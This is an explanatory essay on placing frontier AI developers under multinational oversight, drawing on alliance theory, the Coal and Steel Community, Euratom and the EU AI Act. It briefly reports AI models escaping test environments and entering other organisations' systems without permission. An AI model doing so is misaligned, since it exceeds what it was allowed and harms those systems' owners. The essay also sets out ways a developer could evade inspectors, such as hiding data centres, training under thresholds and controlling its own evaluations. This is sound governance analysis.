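# Binding a frontier AI developer into multinational oversight

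## What binding a developer means, and how one can escape oversight

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Binding such a company means placing it under shared rules and institutions that it cannot easily leave, block or ignore. Several states that hold this authority together can inspect the company, attach conditions to its work or halt that work, wherever the company is based. The European Union has part of such a system in force. Evidence about the rest comes from older industries, looser arrangements among allies and proposals.

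Very few companies develop frontier AI and, apart from the Chinese ones, nearly all have their headquarters, staff and main computing sites in the United States. That makes the United States their home state, whose law governs all three. But their systems can cause harm in any country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases, reported by the developer Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. The next system entered could just as easily be in France or Kenya as in the United States, and neither the French nor the Kenyan government could send an inspector into the laboratory that ran the test.

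A government in that position can try what the literature review *International AI Institutions* calls unilateral extraterritorial regulation. It makes domestic rules and relies on their effects abroad, for instance because foreign firms want to sell in its market or because it controls a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips. Most states have neither a large enough market nor a chokepoint, so they have to pool their authority or persuade the developer's home state to share its own.

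### How an international rule reaches a company

Treaties bind states. If forty governments agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without an inspection, nothing happens to any company until its home state passes a law to that effect and an agency with the power to enforce it does so. The legislature can stall or weaken the law, and the agency can lack the staff or the will to act. The company's duty is therefore about as strong as its home state wants it to be.

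The exception is a supranational body, to which states give the power to issue decisions that bind companies directly, without needing a national law. The High Authority that governed Western Europe's coal and steel firms in the 1950s could itself fine steelmakers, and the European Union's AI Office applies the same principle to AI models. In a treaty design, states accept obligations toward one another and each imposes them on its own companies, which is how international inspectors can enter private chemical plants. In the looser alliance design, a group of friendly states shares testing, access or ownership, usually with the developer's home state in the lead, as when Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before their release.

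In practice, the designs differ in whose consent they need and for how long. A treaty needs a home state that remains willing to enforce it. An alliance arrangement may need the goodwill of both the home state and the company, sometimes with no law behind it. A supranational body needs either the home state as a member or a market the company will not give up. The United States is not in the European Union, for example, but the AI Office reaches American developers because they do business in Europe. *International AI Institutions* notes a drift in American policy away from treaties and toward nonbinding international agreements. If that holds, the alliance design is the easiest to start and to abandon.

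### Where the idea of binding comes from

Scholars of international relations worked out the idea for states, mostly to explain how weaker countries live with a much stronger one.

In *Alliances, 1815–1945*, an essay from 1976, the historian Paul Schroeder (2004) sets out jurists' narrow definition of an alliance as a treaty committing independent states to aid each other with armed force in specified circumstances. The essay's subtitle, "Weapons of Power and Tools of Management", refers to a further use, since states have also joined alliances to manage their allies. A government that fears a reckless neighbour may do better to join a pact that gives it a claim to be consulted than to stay outside. Anderson, in *Weapon of Power, Matrix of Management*, finds this function in NATO from its beginnings and describes "pacts of restraint", in which a strong power manages weaker allies or the parties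 promise one another forbearance. The management can run in either direction. A joint testing scheme for AI models might give London some influence over an American laboratory, but it might equally give Washington influence over what London does with the results.

Joseph Grieco (1995), in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*, considered why weaker states would tie themselves to a stronger one. Under the European exchange-rate system of the 1980s, Germany's central bank dominated its neighbours' monetary policy, yet those neighbours sought a full monetary union, which would tie them to Germany even more closely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, summarises his answer as a "voice-opportunity thesis", which holds that weaker states accept institutional ties with a stronger partner because the ties let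 them influence its policies and avoid subordination. German decisions would affect the neighbours in any case, and a common central bank at least gave them a say. Countries without a frontier developer are in much the same position toward the developers in California.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts the logic and objects that it explains only half the bargain. Why would Germany agree?

The best-known answer comes from *After Victory*, by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000). He argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. To build a lasting order, it must accept limits on its own power, because weaker states will not commit while they fear being dominated or abandoned. In exchange, the leader locks in rules that it wrote at the height of its strength. Ikenberry thinks this trade is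 easiest when the gap in power is widest, since the leader is then better able to give up short-term gains, and that commitments hold better among democracies. His main example is the United States between 1944 and 1951, which led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations and NATO. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call the reciprocal version "co-binding". They point to NATO, whose members deliberately made it hard to leave by setting up joint commands and planning their forces together.

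Ikenberry's argument gives Washington a reason to accept oversight of its developers, because rules it helps write now could outlast its lead. But his cases all follow major wars, which had destroyed the old order and left every state needing a new one. The American lead in AI arose in peacetime, with no settlement to negotiate, so there is less pressure to make such a bargain.

### The strong comply while it suits them

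The standing objection to all this is that a powerful state will follow an institution's rules only as long as they serve it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni models this problem with two states, one rising and one declining, that are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the rising state wins everything with probability P, and each side loses C whatever the outcome, so the declining state can expect (1 − P) − C from a war.

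Suppose, for illustration, that C is 0.1 and that P is 0.4 today and 0.8 in ten years. War is worth 0.5 to the declining state today but will be worth only 0.1 in ten years, so the rising state will then need to offer only 0.1 to keep the peace. Both would gain from a permanent settlement that gave the declining state 0.6 and the rising state 0.4, since the rising state expects only 0.3 from fighting now. The rising state can promise such a settlement, but in ten years it will have no reason to honour the promise, and the declining state knows this.

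Although nobody expects war over an AI model, the underlying problem is the same: a developer or home state that is growing stronger makes promises today that it will be tempted to break once it is stronger. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni doubts that reputation or the hope of future cooperation can make a state keep its word when the stakes are high. She proposes fixing voting weights when the agreement is made, requiring unanimity for any later change that would shift power among the members, and giving members more to lose by leaving. States can do this by exchanging "hostages", meaning assets they would lose on leaving, or by investing in things that have little value outside the partnership. A shared currency is one of her examples. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a large data centre on another member's soil, which the host could switch off.

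The objectors have considerable historical evidence on their side. Ikenberry himself concedes that after 1945 the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) finds that the United States increasingly contests the inclusive institutions it once set up and is moving toward more exclusive ones. The paper attributes this to a trade-off, built into such orders, between including other states and keeping control.

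So the objection seems right about promises. It has less force where the parties have changed what they would lose by leaving, which one can examine case by case. A company is easier to bind than a state in that it has customers, bank accounts and staff within reach of foreign courts. It may also have a government's support, which would make it harder to bind.

### Five ways out

Suppose the home state of a hypothetical developer, Tarn, has set up a common inspectorate with four other states, and Tarn wants to avoid the inspectorate. It has five broad ways to do so, most of them legal.

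One way to escape oversight is through jurisdiction. The inspectors ask for the records of Tarn's latest model, and Tarn's own government declares the records a national security secret and forbids the company to hand them over. Tarn is then obeying the law at home when it refuses the inspectors. If its government won't block the handover, Tarn can move its headquarters and its next data centre to a sixth country that never joined.

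Tarn can also stay where it is and arrange its work to fall outside the rule's scope. Suppose inspectors may examine only models whose training run, the computation that produces the model, took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Tarn could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make up the lost capability by letting the model reason for longer each time someone uses it. If the rule instead applied only to released models, Tarn could keep its best model in-house and use it for research.

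Concealment means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. For example, Tarn declares three data centres to the inspectorate but trains its largest model at a fourth, which a subsidiary rents under another name.

Dominance is harder to see from outside, because the inspections go ahead on schedule. The inspectorate owns no computers that can run Tarn's models, so it tests them on Tarn's machines, with software that Tarn's engineers wrote. Several of the inspectorate's senior staff also hope to work at Tarn. Dominance can also come from the home state, if it pays most of the inspectorate's budget and can veto its findings.

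The last way to escape oversight is for the home state to withdraw. It gives six months' notice under the withdrawal clause and leaves before Tarn finishes its next model. A company can also escape on its own, more crudely, by ignoring an order to halt and paying a fine equal to a few days' revenue.

Measures that block one way of escaping oversight can make another more likely. Intrusive inspection gives a developer more reason to move abroad. Giving the home state a veto may persuade it to stay, but also lets it dominate the oversight body, which is close to the trade-off that Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues describe.

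### The American starting point in late 2026

Any multinational arrangement would have to build on or work around what the United States already asks of its developers. As of early December 2026, the main element is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent shift away from that approach and toward what the president called self-policing.

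The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
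3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding on anyone. A commentary on Mondaq notes that it lacks penalties, a supervising agency, qualifications or independence standards for the auditors, testing methods, and any duty to publish the results. The company picks and pays the auditor. The text does say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

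On December 3 the administration set deadlines for some of these commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for implementing the internal controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then too.

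Deadlines make the accord easier to check but no harder to leave. It covers only its six signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks what would happen if a new frontier laboratory declined to follow the standard. No foreign government is a party, and each company's audit reports go to its own directors.

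The document may have more force than its wording suggests. The Cato Institute notes that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company for breaking them. It also worries that nothing limits what else the government could do, and cites export controls, which it says have already served as a de facto market ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US government evidently can coerce an American developer, but the accord gives other governments no share in that power.

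## Coal, steel and nuclear fuel firms under direct European authority

The European Coal and Steel Community and Euratom are the closest precedents for a supranational design. After the Second World War, foreign governments controlled the coal and steel industry of the Ruhr in West Germany. France and its neighbours then replaced that one-sided control with the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952 and governed their own companies as well. Euratom followed in 1958 for civil nuclear material.

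### From the Ruhr Authority to the Coal and Steel Community

The United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up the International Authority for the Ruhr in April 1949. France had earlier proposed separating the region from Germany, but Britain had refused. The authority had formal powers to supervise the Ruhr's production, trade and ownership, but it mostly fixed how much coal West Germany had to export each quarter and relied on the occupation authorities to enforce compliance.

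The three large powers each had three votes on its council, and the three small ones had one each. West Germany received three votes when it joined, bringing the total to fifteen. While coal was plentiful, the council agreed its first four quarterly allocations unanimously. Then the Korean War caused a shortage, and the other members outvoted the Germans on exports in each of the first three quarters of 1951.

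A replacement was already under negotiation. In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had proposed that France and Germany pool their coal and steel with any other European country that wished to join. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris in April 1951. The treaty created a nine-member executive called the High Authority, along with a council of ministers, an assembly and a court.

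West Germany gained little voting power from the change. The treaty allowed at most two Germans among the nine members, or 22%, compared with West Germany's 20% of the votes on the Ruhr Authority's council, and it forbade those two to take instructions from Bonn. But French and Belgian steelmakers now came under the same rules as German ones, and German negotiators had helped to write those rules. The Ruhr Authority would also close once the parliaments had ratified the treaty.

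American officials, who had no formal seat in the talks, pressed the negotiators to break up the Ruhr's industrial groups. The negotiators agreed to split the German coal sales monopoly into four agencies, the steel group Vereinigte Stahlwerke into thirteen firms and Krupp into two. Coal and steel companies opposed the plan, as did Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the German Social Democrats.

West Germany accepted shared control of its strongest industries when foreigners already controlled them on worse terms. The United States has no such motive, because no foreign body controls its AI laboratories. Its position looks more like Britain's in 1950. British coal and steel were free of foreign control, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, declined to hand them to an authority he called "utterly undemocratic". Other governments could recreate the German incentive only by first imposing restrictions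 on American developers that a shared regime would lift, such as separate national market bans.

### What the High Authority could do to a company

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) made the High Authority's decisions binding on a company in every detail. The Authority could also issue recommendations, which set a goal but left the means open, and opinions, which were not binding.

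The High Authority's most basic power was to demand information from firms and check it. If a steelmaker with yearly sales of 365 million francs, or one million a day, refused to hand over its order books, the High Authority could fine it up to 3.65 million francs, plus up to 50,000 francs for each further day of refusal. It could also send officials to the steelworks, where they had the same powers as the country's own tax inspectors.

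The High Authority could require companies to submit their investment plans in advance, but it could usually only comment on them. If a plan depended on subsidies or other help that the treaty banned, the Authority's objection was binding, and the company could spend only its own money on the project. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a duty to report a training run before starting it, and the oversight body could veto the run in a few defined cases.

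The treaty banned agreements to fix prices, share out markets or restrict production, though the High Authority could permit some joint buying and selling. Mergers needed its prior approval. The Authority could order companies to separate if they merged without approval and the merger failed the treaty's tests, and it could arrange a forced sale if they ignored the order. The European Commission took over the High Authority's work in 1967 and used the cartel rules for decades. *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990), for instance, dealt with an agreement among producers of cold-rolled stainless steel.

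The treaty set a separate ceiling on fines for each kind of breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Evading a demand for information, or knowingly giving false information | 1% of annual sales, plus 5% of average daily sales for each day the breach continued |
| Taking part in a banned cartel | Twice the sales of the products concerned, with a ceiling of up to 10% of annual sales if the cartel restricted production, technical development or investment |
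| Merging without approval | 10% of the value of the assets acquired, rising each month after the first year until the Authority established the breach |
| Breaking the pricing rules | Twice the value of the irregular sales, and double that for a second offence |
| Exceeding a crisis production quota | The value of the excess production |

The rising fine for unapproved mergers is a good way to discourage concealment, because companies owed more the longer they hid the breach. But the percentages applied only to coal and steel sales, so the fine was a weaker deterrent for a company with large interests elsewhere.

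If a company refused to pay, its own country enforced the High Authority's decision through ordinary legal procedures. A minister in that country's government first had to confirm that the decision was authentic, but could add no other condition. Only the Community's Court could suspend enforcement.

The treaty also protected the High Authority from domination. The Authority financed itself through a levy on coal and steel production, so it did not need governments to vote it an annual budget. The levy could not exceed 1% of the products' average value unless two-thirds of the Council agreed. The Authority's members could hold no interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterwards, a rule that would disqualify the inspectors who hoped to work at Tarn.

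Companies got a hearing before any fine and had a month to appeal to the Court. The Court could annul a decision if the High Authority had exceeded its competence, broken an essential procedural rule, violated the treaty or abused its power. It could redo the Authority's economic analysis only if the Authority had abused its powers or clearly misread the law. An appeal did not normally suspend the decision, so a company had to comply while its appeal was pending. The main exception was an order to break up a merger, a step that is hard to reverse.

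The High Authority could not disclose business secrets such as a company's cost breakdown or commercial relations, and a company harmed by a leak could sue the Authority for damages. Damages suit a steelmaker whose production costs have reached a competitor. They would help an AI developer less if its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked, because nobody can recall every copy of a file.

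### Crisis powers that depended on the governments

The High Authority's strongest power over production was to set quotas if demand fell so far that the Community faced a "manifest crisis", but it needed the Council's agreement. That normally took a majority of the six governments, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel. Only West Germany and France produced that much, so together they could block a quota.

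In the coal crisis of 1958–59, cheap oil and imported coal left European mines with growing stocks that they could not sell. The High Authority asked the Council in 1959 to agree to crisis measures, but the governments refused, with France and West Germany among the opponents. As a result, the Authority could not ration production during the slump, despite its powers to inspect and fine firms.

In October 1980, with the steel industry in a long depression, the Commission declared a manifest crisis with the Council's agreement and set quotas for individual steelmakers, which lasted until 1988. The Commission used the same treaty article that the High Authority had tried and failed to use in 1959, so the legal power cannot explain the different outcome. By 1980 the governments were willing to let a common body order the cuts.

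An AI authority built this way could inspect a developer every month and still be unable to halt a dangerous training run, because it would need the consent of the government with the most to lose. The treaty had a different rule for the opposite emergency, a serious shortage of coal or steel. In a shortage, the High Authority had to propose measures unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. If the ministers then could not agree on how to share supplies, the High Authority divided them among the member states itself. A similar rule would let an AI authority act when ministers disagreed, but it would be much harder to get a developer's home state to sign a treaty containing it.

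### Euratom's inspectors and the defence exemption

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has the narrower task of checking that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), plant operators must declare their installations' basic technical characteristics to the European Commission and keep records of their material. The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It consults a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits.

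Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need for the inspection. National officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. Where delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. Once an order is issued, the state must ensure that the inspectors get in.

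Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, contrasts these powers with those of classic international organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and finds equal powers only in European competition law. Kilb, who worked for Euratom, says these powers are why no major case of diversion has come to light since 1958. That record is encouraging, but it comes from the body responsible for finding diversions and cannot include any that inspectors missed.

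The checks are a form of bookkeeping. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) divides nuclear sites into areas where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. If an area starts with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 350, its books should show 1,050. If staff measure only 1,048, two kilograms are "unaccounted for" and someone must explain the difference. Inspectors also use cameras, and the Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's science service, has built an AI tool that cuts the number of recorded events people must review by 98%.

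A discrepancy in nuclear material accounts can come from poor measurement or record-keeping rather than theft. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* concerned missing material at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A new inventory considerably reduced the shortfall, and inspectors found unmeasured tanks and unrecorded transfers.

Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, Euratom also owns all special fissile material subject to its safeguards, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Whoever lawfully holds the material still has an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they meet the treaty's obligations. The founders fought over the scheme between 1955 and 1957. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France argued that a common supply monopoly would guarantee equal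 access and effective control. But from 1965 the French government stopped informing Euratom's supply agency of its transactions, according to a case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

Safeguards cannot cover material that is being specially processed for defence, or that has been placed in a military establishment after such processing. According to a second InforMEA summary, the Commission complained that Britain had not told it about plans to decommission a military reactor in London, and the Court ruled in 2005 that the treaty did not cover military installations at all. The current regulation applies special procedures in France, where some installations may serve both civil and military production.

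A military exemption for uranium applies to a particular batch in a particular place, but an AI developer can sell the same model to a bank and to a defence ministry. If military use exempted the model from inspection, one defence contract might exempt the whole laboratory. If it did not, foreign inspectors would be examining a system that the home state's armed forces relied on. Any joint regime would have to accept one of these outcomes or require separate military versions.

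### ANF Lingen under administration

The clearest case of Euratom's power over a company involved Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF Lingen), which made nuclear fuel at a plant in north-western Germany with about 200 employees. It regularly received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington, and sent the empty containers back. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes what went wrong, beginning with a forgotten pallet.

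On 8 May 1990 staff moved two containers to remove a box of uranium pellets, then mistakenly left them on a pallet outside, near the store for empty containers. They still held three boxes of low-enriched uranium, about 147 kilograms in total. Three days later another employee, preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers, assumed the radioactivity labels on the two containers were out of date and replaced them with labels saying "empty". The uranium travelled by lorry to Luxembourg and by cargo plane to Seattle. It reached Richland on 15 May, and a routine radiation check there revealed it. ANF Lingen told the Commission the next day.

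Euratom's general rule required advance notice for any export above one "effective kilogram", a unit that reflects how useful the material would be for a weapon. For uranium of this kind, the current regulation multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. The three boxes, enriched to 2.7% and 3.95%, come to less than 0.2 effective kilograms, far below the general threshold. The Commission still had grounds to object because its 1985 special provisions for the Lingen plant required notice of smaller exports too. An industry-wide threshold can miss important activity at a particular site, so an AI authority could likewise write extra conditions for each large laboratory.

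The Commission accepted that the company had not meant to divert anything. It still found the negligence serious, because the company had no second check that would have caught the mistake. The treaty provides for four sanctions of increasing severity: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administration, and the withdrawal of nuclear material. The Commission thought a warning too weak and chose outside administration.

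The administrators' remit covered only safeguards, but within it they could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff. Their task was to check the company's internal rules, amend them if necessary and supervise their use. The treaty required the German government to agree to the Commission's choice of administrators, so Bonn could have blocked the appointments by refusing every name. It gave its agreement in a letter of 15 August, as the European Commission (1990) recorded when it made the appointments.

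ANF Lingen went to court on 6 October. Under Euratom's rules, unlike those of the Coal and Steel Community, an appeal against a sanction suspends it until the Court orders otherwise. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the company argued that officials from Lower Saxony had already made it tighten security, that it had introduced radiation checks on outgoing empty containers, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of imposing the sanction. The company also said, and the Court accepted, that it had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 without a similar error.

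The judges gave more weight to the company having learned of the loss from somebody else. On 7 December they ordered immediate enforcement, two weeks before the administration was due to end. The appeal had therefore suspended the sanction's legal force for about half of its four months. This mattered little in practice because ANF Lingen did not object to the administrators staying, but a less cooperative company could have kept them out for most of the term. The Court of Justice's final judgment, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came two years after the administrators' term had ended.

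An AI laboratory might face a comparable sanction after an incident like those Anthropic reported, in which models escaped a test environment. A small outside team would spend four months rewriting the laboratory's containment rules, with power to give orders to the engineers who run the tests. This would be more precise than a fine and less drastic than banning the model, and it suits a company that has been careless rather than defiant. Enforcing it against a hostile company would require local courts and police. The European Commission can also impose milder sanctions. In 2021 it warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre about its unreliable accounts and gave it three months to report on corrections.

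### Where the comparison with AI developers weakens

All these powers depended on where a firm operated. The Treaty of Paris covered companies that produced coal or steel in the members' European territories, and a company could not move a coal seam to another country to avoid the rules. ANF Lingen's American ownership gave it no protection because its plant was in Germany. A frontier developer with its main computing sites in the United States has no such plant for European inspectors to enter, and the EU's AI Act reaches it mainly through its sales in Europe.

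Even material on European soil can fall outside Euratom rules if its owner is elsewhere. A Brazilian state company, Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, had leased uranium to an American trader that went bankrupt. The uranium was enriched in Germany, and the Brazilian company argued that nobody had obtained the Commission's permission to export it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Court ruled permission unnecessary, because a company seated outside the member states did not carry on regulated activities there. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) dates the ruling to 12 September 2006. A foreign developer that rents a European data centre could raise the same question about who is responsible for the training run. A rule that also placed duties on the data centre's operator would settle this in advance.

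Leaving was also hard for the member states. The Treaty of Paris ran for fifty years, and its hundred articles included no withdrawal procedure. Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020. Until then the Commission's inspectorate had run the central accounting system for Britain's civil nuclear sites, as the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) explains, and Britain had to legislate for a replacement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recommends building in this sort of burden on members that leave. A government that depended on a joint AI inspectorate for its testing would face a similar burden.

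Measurement is a harder problem. Steel can be measured in tonnes, and uranium removed from a plant shows up as a shortfall in the inventory, but a developer that copies a model to an undeclared server still has the original, so nothing is missing. Accounting might work better for AI chips, which a site can count. But Euratom's inspectors also have a formula for estimating roughly how dangerous a given quantity of uranium is. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in what they can do.

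## The EU AI Office and the American laboratories

The European Union's AI Act relies on training computation despite this weakness. It classifies a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models, unless its developer can show otherwise. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make such models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. By early December it had put formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that got out of their test environments, but had not opened proceedings against either company.

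### How a European law reaches a company in California

Unlike Euratom's rules, the AI Act applies to companies with no plant or office in Europe, because its duties apply to the sale of the product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, cloud service, app or API (an interface that lets other software use the model). A developer whose staff and data centres are all in California therefore comes under the Act once it offers its model to customers in Lisbon.

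Every provider must keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. *Article 55*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware that holds it.

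A developer can't count on escaping these duties by training just below the threshold. If Tarn stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission could still designate its model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of outside experts, but it would have to show that the model was as capable as the most advanced ones. Above the threshold, it would be up to Tarn to show otherwise. Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and can then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

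Keeping its best model in-house is a better way for a developer to avoid the Act, though the Act limits this option. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act would probably apply to a developer that ran an unreleased model inside its Dublin office. If only researchers in San Francisco used the model, it would be much harder to argue that it had reached the EU market.

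A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. Under *Article 54* (also in Mishcon de Reya's copy), the representative checks that the company has done its paperwork, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Office somebody within reach of European courts, and possibly an early warning. But the article does not require the representative to hold a copy of the model or money to pay fines, so the Office still depends on the company for both.

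### The code of practice

The Act's duties are so broad that a developer and a regulator could argue for years over what "adequate" cybersecurity means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes the duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

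The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Google and Microsoft also signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

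A company can easily decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but Meta is still subject to the Act. This is the main difference from the White House accord, where a company that declines to sign has made no commitments.

### From a request for information to a recall

Suppose Tarn sells its model in Europe, and the AI Office doubts its claim that the model cannot help criminals attack a power grid. The Office would probably begin with an informal "technical compliance dialogue", which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". If Tarn's answers were not good enough, the Office could use its formal powers.

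The Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets it demand the documents Tarn already had to draw up, along with anything else it needs to judge whether Tarn complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers still leave doubt, Article 92 of the same text allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without waiting for inadequate answers from the company. The article mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and Tarn's lawyers could have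 argued at length over what that covers.

The European Commission settled much of the argument over evaluators' access in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. They may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, had supported this list in the draft, arguing that tests through an API alone miss some systemic risks.

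The regulation also addresses some of the ways a developer could control its own evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so that Tarn cannot slow the tests, and can require Tarn to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were trying. When it picks outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one, looking back at least twelve months. The evaluators may still be working on Tarn's machines, and they would have to trust that the model they were testing was the one Tarn sells.

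Euratom's inspectors have had the power to enter buildings since the 1950s, but Articles 91 to 93 do not give it to the AI Office's staff. Mondaq describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, but it covers AI systems rather than the models underneath them. The AI Office could use that power to investigate a chatbot that a developer had built on its own model. To examine the model itself, the Office has to wait for the developer to open a connection to it, and can propose a fine if the developer refuses.

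If the evaluation of Tarn's model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards. The Commission can also ask Tarn to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Tarn can be fined for ignoring any of these requests. It can avoid a request by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

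The Commission can move faster in an emergency. The July regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping an unreleased model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the articles on evaluations and fines that the regulation cites as its basis do not mention interim measures.

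None of these measures can stop a training run. A model recalled from the European market could still run in California and break into a computer in Lyon. The High Authority could forbid a steelmaker to use outside money for a new mill, but the Commission can only keep an AI developer's product off the European market.

### Fines, appeals and secrets

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure.

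Article 101 sets no daily rate for fines, unlike the High Authority's fines for withholding information, which grew each day, though the Commission does consider how long a breach lasted. A fine of three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a company that expected to earn more than that from a forbidden model might simply pay. Losing access to the whole European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

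Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by stalling for a few months.

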